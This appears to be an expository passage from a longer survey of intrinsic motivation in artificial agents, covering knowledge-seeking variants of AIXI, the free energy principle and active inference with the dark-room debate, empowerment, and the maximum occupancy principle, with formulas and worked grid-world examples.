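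*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* shows that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a measure of intelligence based on expected reward over all computable tasks, weighted by simplicity. AIXI has the highest possible score on this measure by definition. Yet AIXI can settle into poor behaviour, because it explores only when it expects exploration to bring more reward, and it may stop too soon. Aslanides cites Laurent Orseau's theorem that in some environments AIXI's value stays below the optimum by half the possible range forever. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, but not necessarily what would have happened if it had acted differently.

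### Agents that want only to know

Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, raised a second objection to AIXI, that it isn't fully autonomous because it depends on a "teacher" to define its rewards. He kept AIXI's beliefs and replaced the reward. In one version, the reward is the surprisal of each observation under the agent's own mixture, −log₂ ξ(e). In another, it is −ξ(e). Both agents seek observations they think improbable, and the expected reward of the first is the entropy of the mixture's prediction, so these are entropy-seeking agents.

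If every environment the agent considers is deterministic, seeking entropy is the same as seeking knowledge. Each hypothesis predicts one observation with certainty, so the agent is unsure what it will see only when its hypotheses disagree, and whatever it sees will rule some of them out. Once hypotheses can include randomness, this no longer holds, and the entropy seeker is as vulnerable to a noisy TV as any agent that seeks prediction errors.

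Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, therefore defined an agent that maximizes expected information gain about which environment it is in. For a single observation, this is

expected information gain = Σ w(ν) D(ν ‖ ξ)

The information seeker's expected reward is a sum over hypotheses, each contributing according to how far its prediction diverges from the average prediction. If every remaining hypothesis describes a screen as random static, their predictions are identical, so each divergence is zero and the agent expects no reward from watching it. The entropy seeker's expected reward exceeds this sum by exactly the average entropy of the individual hypotheses' predictions, which is the noise.

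Aslanides ran two entropy-seeking agents and one information-seeking agent in a small grid maze with one tile that produced random observations. The entropy seekers got "hooked on noise" and stopped exploring, while the information seeker explored normally.

The theorems about these agents describe their behavior in the limit. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, report that both kinds are strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments, meaning that with probability 1 the value of the agent's policy, measured in its own reward, approaches that of the best policy for the environment. Aslanides states a similar result for the information seeker in general environments, including random ones. Orseau and colleagues show that the information seeker also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't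 take, which AIXI may never do.

With a finite list of hypotheses, an information-seeking agent can't expect to gain more information in total than the entropy of its initial beliefs. Any plan that would separate the remaining hypotheses has a positive expected gain, so the agent has a reason to keep exploring until those hypotheses agree about every plan within its horizon. Orseau and colleagues also show that the agent avoids actions that it expects to lead into inescapable traps, where it would have little left to learn. The guarantee of learning is still weak in that it doesn't limit how long the learning may take.

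No computer can run either agent exactly. Leike and Hutter prove that, for a finite horizon, near-optimal versions of both are "limit computable", meaning that an ordinary program can produce a series of answers that eventually settles on a nearly optimal action, but in general nobody can tell when it has settled. For exactly optimal versions, their proof requires a program that can also look up whether any other program will ever halt, and even that program settles on the answer only eventually.

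### Is knowledge an objective quantity?

Aslanides, following Orseau, argues for studying these agents because, once the designer has chosen a class of hypotheses and a prior, knowledge is "an objective quantity" and the agent no longer depends on an arbitrary reward. The claim is strongest if the theory, rather than the designer, determines those two choices. The class could be all computable environments, since leaving any out would need a justification. The prior could be the one AIXI uses, which *From AGI to ASI* describes as motivated from first principles. Information gain then follows from the rules of probability. Relabeling the observations one for one doesn't change it, as long as the beliefs stay the same. Unlike Schmidhuber's scheme, this approach doesn't require choosing a compressor, because Bayes' rule determines how the agent learns.

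This is probably the best case anyone has made for a canonical reward. Much of this case rests on the prior, whose dependence on the reference machine is a large problem of its own. Even with the prior settled, the designer still has to make other choices.

One choice the designer must make is the horizon, the number of future steps over which the agent counts information. Suppose an agent can gain 1 bit per step where it is, or walk ten steps to a library and gain 100 bits at once. It will stay if its horizon is five steps but walk if its horizon is twenty. Making the horizon infinite doesn't remove the need to choose. Sun and colleagues show that the expected information from flipping a coin of unknown bias grows with the logarithm of the number of flips, so the total is infinite, and an agent can't rank plans that all have infinite value. Discounting later gains solves this for the coin,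 but the designer must then choose a discount factor. They also construct a world with a rapidly growing supply of slot machines, each with more possible outcomes than the last, where the total is infinite even with discounting.

Another choice is whether to rescale the probabilities of the next observation so that they add up to 1. They can add up to less because AIXI's hypotheses include programs that at some point produce no further output, and no algorithm can weed them all out. Leike and Hutter show that this can mislead an entropy seeker. In their example, one action would reveal which of two environments is the true one, and the other would reveal nothing. Without rescaling, the informative action scores 0.43 and the useless one 0.5, so the agent chooses the useless one and learns nothing. Rescaling fixes this.

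Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that there doesn't seem to be a canonical way to redistribute the missing probability. One can read it as the chance that the agent dies, or as ignorance about what happens next. In one of their examples, the two readings lead to opposite behaviour. Action 1 always pays 1, while action 2 pays 2 but leaves half the probability unassigned each time. The first reward is weighted by one half, and each later reward counts half as much as the one before. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. Always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 if the missing probability means death, but 4/3 if it means ignorance and the agent assumes the lowest possible rewards from then on.

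Wyeth and Hutter mainly aim to let AIXI pursue almost any goal. Their version accepts any utility function that assigns a value to each possible history, as long as the function is continuous, which roughly means that events further in the future make less and less difference. Without this condition there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent earns 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at time t, it always does better to wait one more step. Orseau's entropy seekers are special cases, and so is an agent that wants to see as many zeros as possible, if later zeros count for less. The theory of universal agents can thus describe how to pursue knowledge, but it doesn't single out knowledge as the goal. Wyeth and Hutter see this freedom as an advantage for AI alignment, where people may want to specify the goal themselves.

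### The four rooms, and what happens after learning

In the simplest version of the four-room example, the agent knows every rule and lacks only the hidden string. Its expected rewards, in bits, are as follows.

| Room | Surprisal, first visit | Surprisal, each later visit | Information gain, first visit | Information gain, each later visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Static room | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
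| Pattern room | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Switch room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that seeks prediction error or entropy gets 800 bits of reward from a hundred visits to the static room. Replacing one of those visits with a visit to the pattern room would not change its total, because a first look at the string gives the same 8 bits as another screen of static. The agent may therefore never learn the string, which is the only thing it doesn't know. An agent that seeks information goes to the pattern room and gets 8 bits. An agent that already knew the rules would not get those 8 bits from compression progress.

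After that visit, every plan is worth zero to the information seeker, so its behaviour depends on how its designer programmed it to break ties. It might stay in the dark for ever or wander at random, and both would be optimal.

A slightly more ignorant agent behaves quite differently. Suppose it knows the rules of the other three rooms but not that the coins in the static room are fair, and treats each of the eight positions as a coin that could have any bias. It gains about 2.2 bits of information from its first visit there. By the 101st visit, with roughly equal numbers of heads and tails so far, the gain is down to about 0.06 bits, but it never reaches zero. Since the agent has nothing left to learn in the other rooms, even a tiny gain decides where it goes. It visits the pattern room once and spends the rest of its life watching static, as an entropy seeker might. Unlike the entropy seeker,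 it is acquiring real knowledge, because it estimates the biases ever more precisely, but the extra precision seems to have little use.

An agent with AIXI's beliefs would never finish investigating either. Aslanides mentions the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No observation before Tuesday can refute it, and afterwards the agent can replace Tuesday with a later date. Similarly, the dark room might light up on the next visit, or the hidden string might change after a thousand visits. The agent gives such possibilities little weight, but they are all it has left to investigate once it has resolved the more probable ones. Which room it checks next then depends on small differences in the prior probabilities of these remaining possibilities.

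An agent with an external reward to pursue can seek information only when it expects to learn enough. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp follows an information-seeking policy only while the expected gain exceeds a threshold, and otherwise pursues external reward as AIXI would. The threshold falls slowly toward zero, so the agent never stops exploring for good. Leike and Hutter describe a limit-computable version. If the threshold falls at a suitable rate, its average shortfall from the best possible reward tends to zero in every computable environment, including random ones. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes another agent with an external reward. Its shortfall itself, not just the average, tends to zero, provided that it looks only a limited distance ahead.

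## The free energy principle: keeping prediction error low

Curious agents look for observations they can't yet predict. The neuroscientist Karl Friston starts instead from the fact that living things spend most of their time in familiar conditions and die if they stray too far from them. His free energy principle describes every system that lasts as one that keeps its surprisal low. Active inference, a method of building agents based on this principle, gives the agent a probability distribution over the observations it should expect, and the agent acts to bring them about.

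### Why things that last avoid surprise

An animal survives only while its temperature, blood sugar and other vital variables stay within narrow ranges. Suppose we sort its temperature readings into 16 bands. If 97% fall in one band and the rest are spread evenly over the others, the entropy of the readings is about 0.3 bits. If the readings were spread evenly over all 16 bands, the entropy would be 4 bits and the animal would die. Entropy is average surprisal, so an animal that keeps its temperature steady also keeps the average surprisal of its readings low.

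*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents this argument and the main objections to it as a dialogue, in which Friston speaks as a physicist, Thornton as an information theorist and Clark as a philosopher. Friston summarizes the argument as "avoid surprises and you will last longer". He and his critics usually write "surprise" for surprisal. The argument assumes that the animal's characteristic range stays roughly the same over the period in question, which is a fair assumption for an adult fish but less so for a caterpillar.

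The argument is appealing largely because it covers so much. Perception and action reduce surprisal from moment to moment, learning reduces it over a lifetime, and evolution reduces it over generations by favouring bodies and brains that suit their surroundings. Friston argues that the principle also explains why animals perceive at all, because an animal can't keep surprisal low without working out what causes its sensations.

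### Variational free energy

To calculate the surprisal of an observation exactly, an agent would have to add up its probability under every possible cause, which usually takes too much computation. Variational free energy is an upper bound that the agent can calculate. Let o be the observation, x the hidden state of the world behind it, p(o, x) the probability that the agent's model gives to the two together, and q(x) the agent's current beliefs about x. Then

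F = Σ q(x) log₂ [q(x)/p(o, x)]

Since p(o, x) equals p(o) times p(x | o), this is the same as

F = −log₂ p(o) + D( q(x) ‖ p(x | o) )

The first term is the surprisal. The second is the divergence of the agent's beliefs from those that Bayes' rule would give it. A divergence is never negative, so F is never less than the surprisal, and the two are equal when the agent's beliefs match those from Bayes' rule.

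Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1/8 chance that a door is open. An open door always lets in cold air, and a closed one lets it in one time in seven. Cold air then has a probability of 1/4, so its surprisal is 2 bits. When the agent feels cold air but hasn't yet revised its beliefs, its free energy is about 2.46 bits. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the door is open is now 1/2, and once the agent believes this, its free energy falls to 2 bits. Perception, which brings beliefs into line with the evidence, can't lower it further because the surprisal of cold air is still 2 bits. Action can lower the surprisal itself by changing the observation. If the agent shuts the door and feels warm air, which has a probability of 3/4 under the same model, its free energy falls to about 0.42 bits.

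Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, also split free energy in another way:

F = D( q(x) ‖ p(x) ) − Σ q(x) log₂ p(o | x)

The first term, complexity, measures how far the agent has moved from its earlier beliefs. The second measures how badly its new beliefs explain the observation. For the agent that has felt the cold air and revised its beliefs, the two terms are about 0.60 and 1.40 bits. Minimizing free energy therefore means explaining the observation while changing its beliefs as little as possible, which matters for exploration.

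Under simplifying assumptions, free energy becomes a weighted sum of prediction errors (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019, *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*). This connects the principle to predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain's main job is to reduce its prediction errors. These theories have to explain why an agent that feels cold air shuts the door instead of learning to expect the cold. According to *The Problems with Prediction*, the usual answer is precision, the reliability that the brain assigns to a signal. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm and gives little weight to the evidence that the arm is still down. Reflexes then move the arm until the prediction comes true.

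### From a description to a recipe

The free energy principle describes anything that lasts, "from viruses to vegans" in Friston's phrase. He compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which doesn't by itself give the path of any planet. Seth, Millidge and colleagues call it "a framework, not a testable hypothesis" in *Curious Inferences*. A designer can't use a description this general to choose which of all the possible lasting systems to build. The principle also doesn't show that reducing surprisal makes a system last. Thornton points out that we can say an animal adapts by reducing its surprise, or equally that its surprise falls because it has adapted. An animal that eats regularly has predictable blood sugar, but it may eat simply because it is hungry.

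Active inference is more specific. The designer supplies a model of how hidden states produce observations and how actions change those states, a distribution over preferred observations, and a planning horizon. The agent then repeats these steps:

1. Revise its beliefs about the hidden state to lower the free energy of the latest observation.
2. For each possible plan, predict the states and observations that would follow.
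3. Give each plan a score, its expected free energy.
4. Favour the plans with the lowest scores, carry out the first action, and plan again.

The score for one step of a plan π is

G(π) = −E[ log₂ p*(o) ] − E[ D( q(x | o, π) ‖ q(x | π) ) ]

Here p*(o) is the distribution over observations that the designer wants the agent to expect, called the prior preferences. The first term is the average surprisal of the predicted observations under these preferences, so it is small when the plan will probably bring about what the agent prefers. The second term is the expected information gain from the previous section, which lowers the score of plans that will teach the agent something. The variable x can include both the current state and fixed facts about the world, such as the hidden string in the pattern room. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) relates the two terms to Bayesian decision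 theory and the theory of optimal experimental design.

An equivalent formula adds risk, the divergence of the predicted observations from the preferred ones, to ambiguity, the noise that would remain in the observations if the agent knew the hidden state:

G(π) = D( q(o | π) ‖ p*(o) ) + E[ H(o | x) ]

Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, tested an agent of this kind in a T-shaped maze, where a cue elsewhere in the maze reveals whether the reward is in the left or the right arm. In all 200 trials, the agent went to the cue first and then to the correct arm. A planner that gave no value to information reached the correct arm in 82% of trials. The information term helps here, but a planner that sought only the reward would also visit the cue if it took into account what it would learn there.

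The designer chooses how much curiosity is worth relative to the task when setting the preferences, although supporters count avoiding that choice as an advantage of measuring both terms in bits. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) notes that a preference distribution can be read as an exponentiated reward. In bits, the preference distribution p*(o) is proportional to 2^R(o), where R is the reward. Doubling R doubles the differences in the first term and leaves the second unchanged, just as doubling the weight on an external reward leaves an added curiosity bonus unchanged.

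### Preferring zeros in the four rooms

Suppose the agent in the four-room example knows all the rules but not the hidden string, and its designer wants it to see eight zeros. The designer gives eight zeros a preferred probability of 0.5 or 0.9 and divides the remaining probability equally among the other 255 strings. The table shows the expected free energy of a single visit, in bits, with uniform preferences for comparison.

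| Room | Uniform preferences | Eight zeros at 0.5 | Eight zeros at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 8.00 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Static room | 8.00 | 8.96 | 11.27 |
| Pattern room, first visit | 0.00 | 0.96 | 3.27 |
| Pattern room, later visits, if the string isn't all zeros | 8.00 | 8.99 | 11.32 |
| Switch room, all three switches at zero | 8.00 | 1.00 | 0.15 |

With a preference of 0.5, a first look at the pattern room scores 8.96 bits for unwanted observations minus 8 bits for information gained. The total of 0.96 is slightly lower than the dark room's 1.00, so the agent explores once. After that, it chooses only the dark room or the switch room with the switches at zero. With a preference of 0.9, it goes straight to one of these and never learns the string. With uniform preferences, it visits the pattern room once, after which every room scores 8 and it has no reason to choose one over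 another.

The agent stops exploring once the preference for zeros rises above about 0.506. A designer thinking in terms of rewards could easily cross this threshold by accident, because doubling the reward behind a preference of 0.5 raises that preference to about 0.996.

### Why not stay in the dark?

The best-known objection to the free energy principle is that an agent that wants only to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, which few animals do. In a recent book, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith concludes that perception and action must have some purpose beyond avoiding surprise. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes this passage and disputes it.

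Thornton's version of the objection is a dilemma. If the agent takes its probabilities from the raw frequencies of its sensations, the dark room is the best place for it. If it can interpret its sensations in any way, it may have a reason to leave, but then almost any behaviour reduces surprise under some interpretation. He imagines three camera robots at a football match that all see the same pink blob and reduce surprise in different ways. One takes its probabilities from the statistics of the image, finds blobs unremarkable and does nothing. Another expects textured surfaces and wanders about until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The third understands football, realizes that a pink elephant is standing on the pitch, and flees.

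Friston replies that surprisal always depends on a model, and that an animal's body and brain are part of its model. The agent minimizes its average surprise given that model, H(s | m), rather than the entropy of its sensations, H(s), which a dark room would minimize. An animal that evolved in a bright, busy world finds a dark room surprising and leaves, while cave animals stay in the dark because they evolved there. Friston admits that this is a tautology ("Dark-Room agents can only exist if they can exist") and compares it to the tautology in natural selection, where the fit are those that survive.

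Built-in expectations are enough to explain why an animal might leave a dark room, but explaining why it would go looking for something new takes something like information gain. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* treats these as two separate questions.

Clark then asks what determines the niche in which we compare agents and the period over which we average their surprise. Friston answers that for any given environment only one model has the lowest free energy, and that evolution tends to find it. If so, the environment would determine the right expectations, and they might be canonical. But Clark points out that many species share a wood, each adapted to it in its own way. The four-room example also counts against Friston's answer. The lowest possible average surprisal is zero, and an agent can reach it by staying in the dark room, in the pattern room once it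 knows the string, or in the switch room with the switches set as it predicts. So at least three different agents tie for best. In nature most agents that stayed in the dark room would starve, but then the danger of starving rules out that room, rather than any surprise in it.

In 2020 the psychologists Sun and Firestone renewed the objection in *The Dark Room Problem*. They argue that hunger won't drive a surprise minimizer out of the room, because the growing hunger of someone who sits still is easy to predict. They also argue that curiosity can't explain everything people do, since people also dance and give to charity. They accept that an agent which predicts "I don't linger in dark rooms" would leave, but they think that if we can also say people dance because they predict they won't stay still, the theory could accommodate any behaviour. Noam Chomsky made the same complaint about B.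 F. Skinner, who tried to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. When people did things that nobody rewarded, Skinner said that they were reinforcing themselves, and Chomsky objected that this was either false or trivially true.

They also doubt that evolution could have fixed the necessary predictions in place. The prediction "I drink when I'm thirsty" would have to resist all contrary evidence, because otherwise a thirsty agent could simply stop predicting that it will drink. Yet people do go without water during a religious fast or a hunger strike.

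Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that agents make optimistic predictions. The body predicts adequate blood sugar even during a famine, and the mismatch drives it to find food. How firmly an agent holds such a prediction depends on the prediction's precision, which can change. In a hunger striker, a political commitment temporarily has higher precision than the body's signals. A child who expects to be brilliant at mathematics but keeps failing will eventually revise the expectation, turning a goal back into an ordinary belief. Van de Cruys and colleagues insist that the theory is testable because, once we specify an organism's body, niche and initial expectations, everything else has to follow from minimizing prediction error in the long run.

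Seth and colleagues base their answer on the time horizon instead. An agent that wants to avoid surprise over a long future has to learn about the world now, even if learning brings more surprise at first. Expected free energy expresses this trade-off, and they say its information term arises naturally from the mathematics. They concede the approach may never explain poetry or rollercoasters in detail.

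Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, answer both replies. They imagine a "Homeostatic Room" where an intravenous drip and a thermostat meet every bodily need, and they doubt that anyone would stay. In their view, a prediction is optimistic only if the agent wants it to come true, so appealing to optimism brings back the desires that the theory tried to replace. They add that pessimistic predictions work differently. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may bring less cash to prevent it, but an agent that fulfils its predictions would drink more. As for the long-term benefits of exploration, they ask whether "long-term" means a day, a lifetime or the history of the species, and why a dying patient would take one last exciting trip.

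Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, reaches a similar conclusion on the grounds that the theory's resources are limited and include "no desires, no drives, no reward signals". After simulating a simple agent, Baltieri and Buckley instead suggest that the problem comes mainly from assuming that agents need accurate models of the world.

Sun and Firestone's point about optimism seems right to me for goals, and it matters more for artificial agents than for animals.

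An animal inherits its expectations from ancestors that survived, but someone has to write a robot's expectations into it. If the robot moves because it expects "I will see eight zeros", then whoever wrote that expectation chose the robot's goal, even if it is called a prediction.

### Does free energy give a reason to explore?

Seth's three co-authors on that letter were Millidge, Buckley and Tschantz, whose own paper from the same year casts doubt on the claim that curiosity arises naturally. Millidge and colleagues ask what the free energy of a future observation would be if one simply carried the ordinary definition forward. They require the result to keep two properties of variational free energy. It should be a divergence between the agent's updated beliefs and its model, and it should be an upper bound on expected surprisal. The quantity that meets both requirements is the free energy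 of the future:

FEF = E[ log₂ q(x | o) − log₂ p*(o, x) ]

Expected free energy is almost the same:

G = E[ log₂ q(x | π) − log₂ p*(o, x) ]

In both formulas, p*(o, x) is the agent's model after the designer has biased it toward preferred observations. The only difference is that the first formula uses the agent's beliefs after the observation and the second uses its beliefs before it. On average, the two differ by exactly the expected information gain:

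G = FEF − expected information gain

The free energy of the future contains the complexity term from ordinary free energy, which penalizes changes in belief. An agent that minimizes it pursues its preferences while learning as little as possible. Expected free energy rewards learning only because it subtracts information gain, and that subtraction means it is no longer an upper bound on surprisal.

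In the four rooms, with a preference of 0.5 for zeros, the free energy of the future is 8.96 bits for a first visit to the pattern room and 1.00 bit for the dark room, so the agent never looks at the string. If the agent has no separate preferences and scores the future by its own forecasts, the free energy of the future is the entropy of the next observation. That entropy is 8 bits in the pattern room and zero in the dark room, so the critics' prediction is correct here.

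Millidge and colleagues propose a third quantity, the free energy of the expected future, which is the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it wants:

FEEF = D( q(o, x | π) ‖ p*(o, x) )

This contains the same information gain, and it equals ordinary free energy once the observation is known, so an agent can use one formula for both perception and planning. But it also favours states with uncertain observations. With a preference of 0.5, a visit to the static room scores 0.96 every time, while the dark room scores 1.00. The agent would watch static forever, because random strings are slightly closer than constant zeros to a distribution that produces eight zeros only half the time.

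Several researchers have since recovered the exploratory term within ordinary variational inference. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries add "epistemic priors" to the agent's model. These make the agent expect, before it plans, that it will choose actions that keep many states within reach, enter states that give clear observations, and see things that teach it about unknown parameters. With these additions,

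variational free energy = average expected free energy of the plans + complexity + a constant

The complexity term penalizes moving away from the original model. Unlike ordinary priors, the epistemic priors depend on beliefs the agent is still computing. They led agents to seek information in tests on three environments, including a grid world with a key and a locked door.

*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) shows that a planner needs a second correction. If an agent assumes that it will reach its goal and infers what it must have done, it may count on luck. Many people who became rich overnight had bought a lottery ticket, but that doesn't make buying one a good plan. The second correction removes this bias by making the agent commit to a policy that it can carry out. On three grid worlds, agents with both corrections did better than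 agents that lacked either. In October 2026, *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* extended the epistemic priors to agents with three groups of unknown parameters.

Kouw adds a constraint instead of new priors. He confirms that turning expected free energy into a proper variational free energy removes the reward for exploring. He then requires the agent's plans to yield, on average, at least as much information as the entropy of its preferences. In the four rooms this minimum would be 8 bits with uniform preferences, about 5 with zeros at 0.5 and about 1.3 with zeros at 0.9, so an agent with vaguer preferences has to learn more. The constraint gives information gain a weight γ in the score:

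score = E[ log₂ p*(o) ] + γ × expected information gain

When γ is 1, the agent makes the same choices as under expected free energy, and when γ is 0, it has no curiosity. Kouw's method calculates this weight from the constraint, so the designer doesn't tune it directly. With a preference of 0.9, raising γ from 1 to 1.4 would be enough to make the agent choose the pattern room.

These derivations show that curiosity is compatible with minimizing free energy, but not that it follows from doing so, because in each case the researchers add a prior or a constraint that rewards information. Someone who already wants a curious agent may not mind. But for the reward to be canonical, the theory would have to explain why this addition is the right one, and the fact that it makes the agent explore doesn't show that.

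### Leaving out the preferences

Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, avoid choosing preferences by making them uniform. The preference term is then the same for every plan and drops out. Their agent, which they published in July 2026, maximizes

U = I(θ; s′ | s, a) − λ E[ H(s′ | s, a, θ) ]

Here s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state, and θ the unknown rules of the world. The first term is expected information gain. The second, which Furutanpey and Dustdar added, penalizes noise that the agent can't learn to predict. The agent should therefore explore while it has something to learn and then prefer predictable places. In practice, the agent estimates information gain from how often it has tried each action in each state.

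They tested the agent without any task reward in two small grid worlds. In one, where the task was to catch randomly moving butterflies, it caught 3.47 per episode, compared with 2.29 for random movement. In the other, a maze with a single exit, its average success rate peaked at 79% but fell to 4% by the end of training. The formula implies this decline, because an agent that has learned the maze has no further reason to go to the exit.

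In the four rooms, the agent would visit the pattern room once and then avoid the static room. The other three rooms, including the dark one, would be equally good, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the dark room or to leave it.

Removing the preferences still leaves the designer with an arbitrary choice of λ, the weight on the noise penalty, which was 0.5 in the experiments. For the earlier agent that doesn't know whether the static room's coins are fair, a first visit there yields about 2.2 bits of information and 5.8 bits of noise. With λ at 0.5, the visit scores about −0.7, so the agent stays away and never learns whether they are. With λ at 0.25, the visit scores about +0.8, and the agent goes in. Without the penalty, the formula is expected information gain, which still depends on a prior and a horizon.

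### Who sets the preferences?

In most of these experiments, the designer chooses the agent's preferences. Kouw gave the reward in his maze a preferred probability of 0.998, but the theory gives no reason to choose 0.998 over 0.6. The choice of observation matters even more than the number. If the designer of the four-room agent had assigned a preferred probability of 0.9 to 00000101 instead of eight zeros, the agent would have gone to the switch room, set the switches to 101 and stayed there, even with the same rooms and formula.

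For animals, *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* derives the preferences from the phenotype, meaning a creature's kind of body and way of life. People don't expect to spend long in a dark room, though a bat might. Van de Cruys and colleagues add that people acquire other goals by habit or adopt them from parents and friends. These are plausible accounts of where human goals come from, but they depend on an evolutionary and social history, which an artificial agent lacks unless its designer provides one.

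The agent could instead learn to prefer whatever it observes most often. It would then tend to keep the habits it formed first. An agent that started in the dark room would come to prefer zeros, and one that started in the switch room would come to prefer its own first settings. The designer would still influence the goal indirectly, by choosing where the agent starts and how quickly its preferences become fixed.

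## Control, variety and continual adaptation as rewards

Someone must choose the observations that an active inference agent prefers. Three other proposals don't use preferred observations, and none of them rewards knowledge or predictability alone. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions could change what it later perceives. The maximum occupancy principle rewards the agent for acting in varied ways and reaching varied states. Interactivity rewards behaviour that is complex in itself but predictable from the agent's past.

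### Empowerment

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use the example of a corkscrew to introduce the idea that having options is good, whatever one later wants to do with them. Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, had already turned this idea into a formula. They noticed that Othello players do better when they keep many moves available. Sugar similarly gives a bacterium more options, as social status does for a chimpanzee and money for a person.

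Simply counting an agent's actions would not be enough, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have several results. Klyubin and colleagues instead treat the world as a noisy telephone line on which the agent sends messages to itself. The agent sends a message by acting, and receives it by reading its sensors n steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of this line, the greatest amount of information it can carry:

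E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the current state, A is a sequence of n actions, S′ is the observation that follows them, and p(a) is the probability of picking each sequence. Because empowerment is a maximum over p(a), it depends on which actions are available to the agent, regardless of which it takes. An agent with this reward estimates E for the states it can reach and moves to the one with the highest value.

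The mutual information in the formula splits into two parts:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H(S′) is the variety of things the agent might observe, and H(S′ | A) is the variety that remains once we know what it did, which is the part it doesn't control. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, accordingly describes empowerment as variety combined with controllability. Suppose an agent has four buttons and each lights its own lamp. Its empowerment is 2 bits. If a faulty circuit lights a random lamp half the time, the variety is still 2 bits, but the agent doesn't control about 1.55 of them, so its empowerment falls to about 0.45 bits. Without noise, the agent controls all the variety, and its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations it can bring about.

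An agent's empowerment includes only control whose effects the agent can perceive. If you can make a particular neuron fire but never perceive any result, this ability adds nothing to your empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can detect the firing.

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin and colleagues demonstrated empowerment on an endless grid. The agent could step in four directions or stay still, and a sensor measured its position. In five steps it could reach 61 cells, so its five-step empowerment was log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits, wherever it stood. They then put a box in one cell.

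| Box | What the agent senses | Five-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Its own position, with or without the box's | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lower near the box |
| Pushable | Its own position only | 5.93 bits everywhere |
| Pushable | Its own position and the box's | 5.93 to 7.79 bits, higher near the box |

A fixed box puts a few cells out of the agent's reach, while a pushable box adds options because the agent can finish in the same cell with the box in different places. This gives at most about 220 combinations. The formula has no term for boxes, yet it draws the agent toward a movable box and away from an immovable one. The agent is drawn to the movable box only if the designer has given it a sensor for the box.

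*Keep Your Options Open* (2008) reports a harder test, with a pole hinged to a cart that the agent could push left or right. Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment as the amount of information ten pushes could carry about the pole's final angle, sorted into 101 ranges. If the pole leaned too far, it would fall whatever the agent did, so empowerment was zero. At each step the controller chose the push that led to higher empowerment, and it kept the pole balanced although balancing was not its assigned task. The controller used a complete model of the cart's physics, so the test shows how an agent behaves when it maximizes empowerment and already has such a model.

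Salge and colleagues regard empowerment as a complement to curiosity, useful once the agent knows how its immediate surroundings work. They say it isn't meant to make an agent explore. An agent with plenty of control over its surroundings has no reason to find out more about them.

Empowerment also depends on the horizon n. With a horizon of one step, an agent in an open field has the same empowerment as one in a room whose walls are one step away. In a maze of 100 cells, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, and the agent prefers central places. With a horizon of 100 steps, it can reach every cell from every other, so its empowerment is about 6.64 bits everywhere and it has no preferences. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings so powerful that nothing in the world stands out for them. A sensor that recorded every past action would also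 make empowerment equal everywhere, since every sequence of actions would produce a different reading.

Recent versions still require such choices. The formula in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a matrix that selects which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control, and added sensor noise keeps the capacity finite. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures the empowerment of a person who shares an environment with a robot. Its measure lets later actions depend on earlier observations and counts the whole path instead of only its end. On the endless grid without a box, ten steps give 7.8 bits if we count end positions but 23.2 bits if we count paths.

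### Maximum occupancy

An agent that has reached a highly empowered state has little reason to do anything there. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, tested an empowerment agent that needed food, and found that it shuttled endlessly between a food source and the middle of a room. They propose the opposite of the usual view of reward. On their maximum occupancy principle, an agent doesn't move in order to eat, but eats in order to go on moving. The reward for one step is

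r = −α log₂ π(a | s) − β log₂ p(s′ | s, a)

Here π(a | s) is the probability with which the agent's own policy chose the action, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of the state that followed. The agent therefore earns most when it does something it rarely does and arrives somewhere it was unlikely to arrive. On average, the reward is a weighted sum of two entropies:

E[r] = α H(A | s) + β H(S′ | s, a)

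The weight α must be positive, but β may be zero. The agent maximizes the sum of these rewards, with a discount factor γ for later ones. Unlike a curiosity reward, this one doesn't fade as the agent learns.

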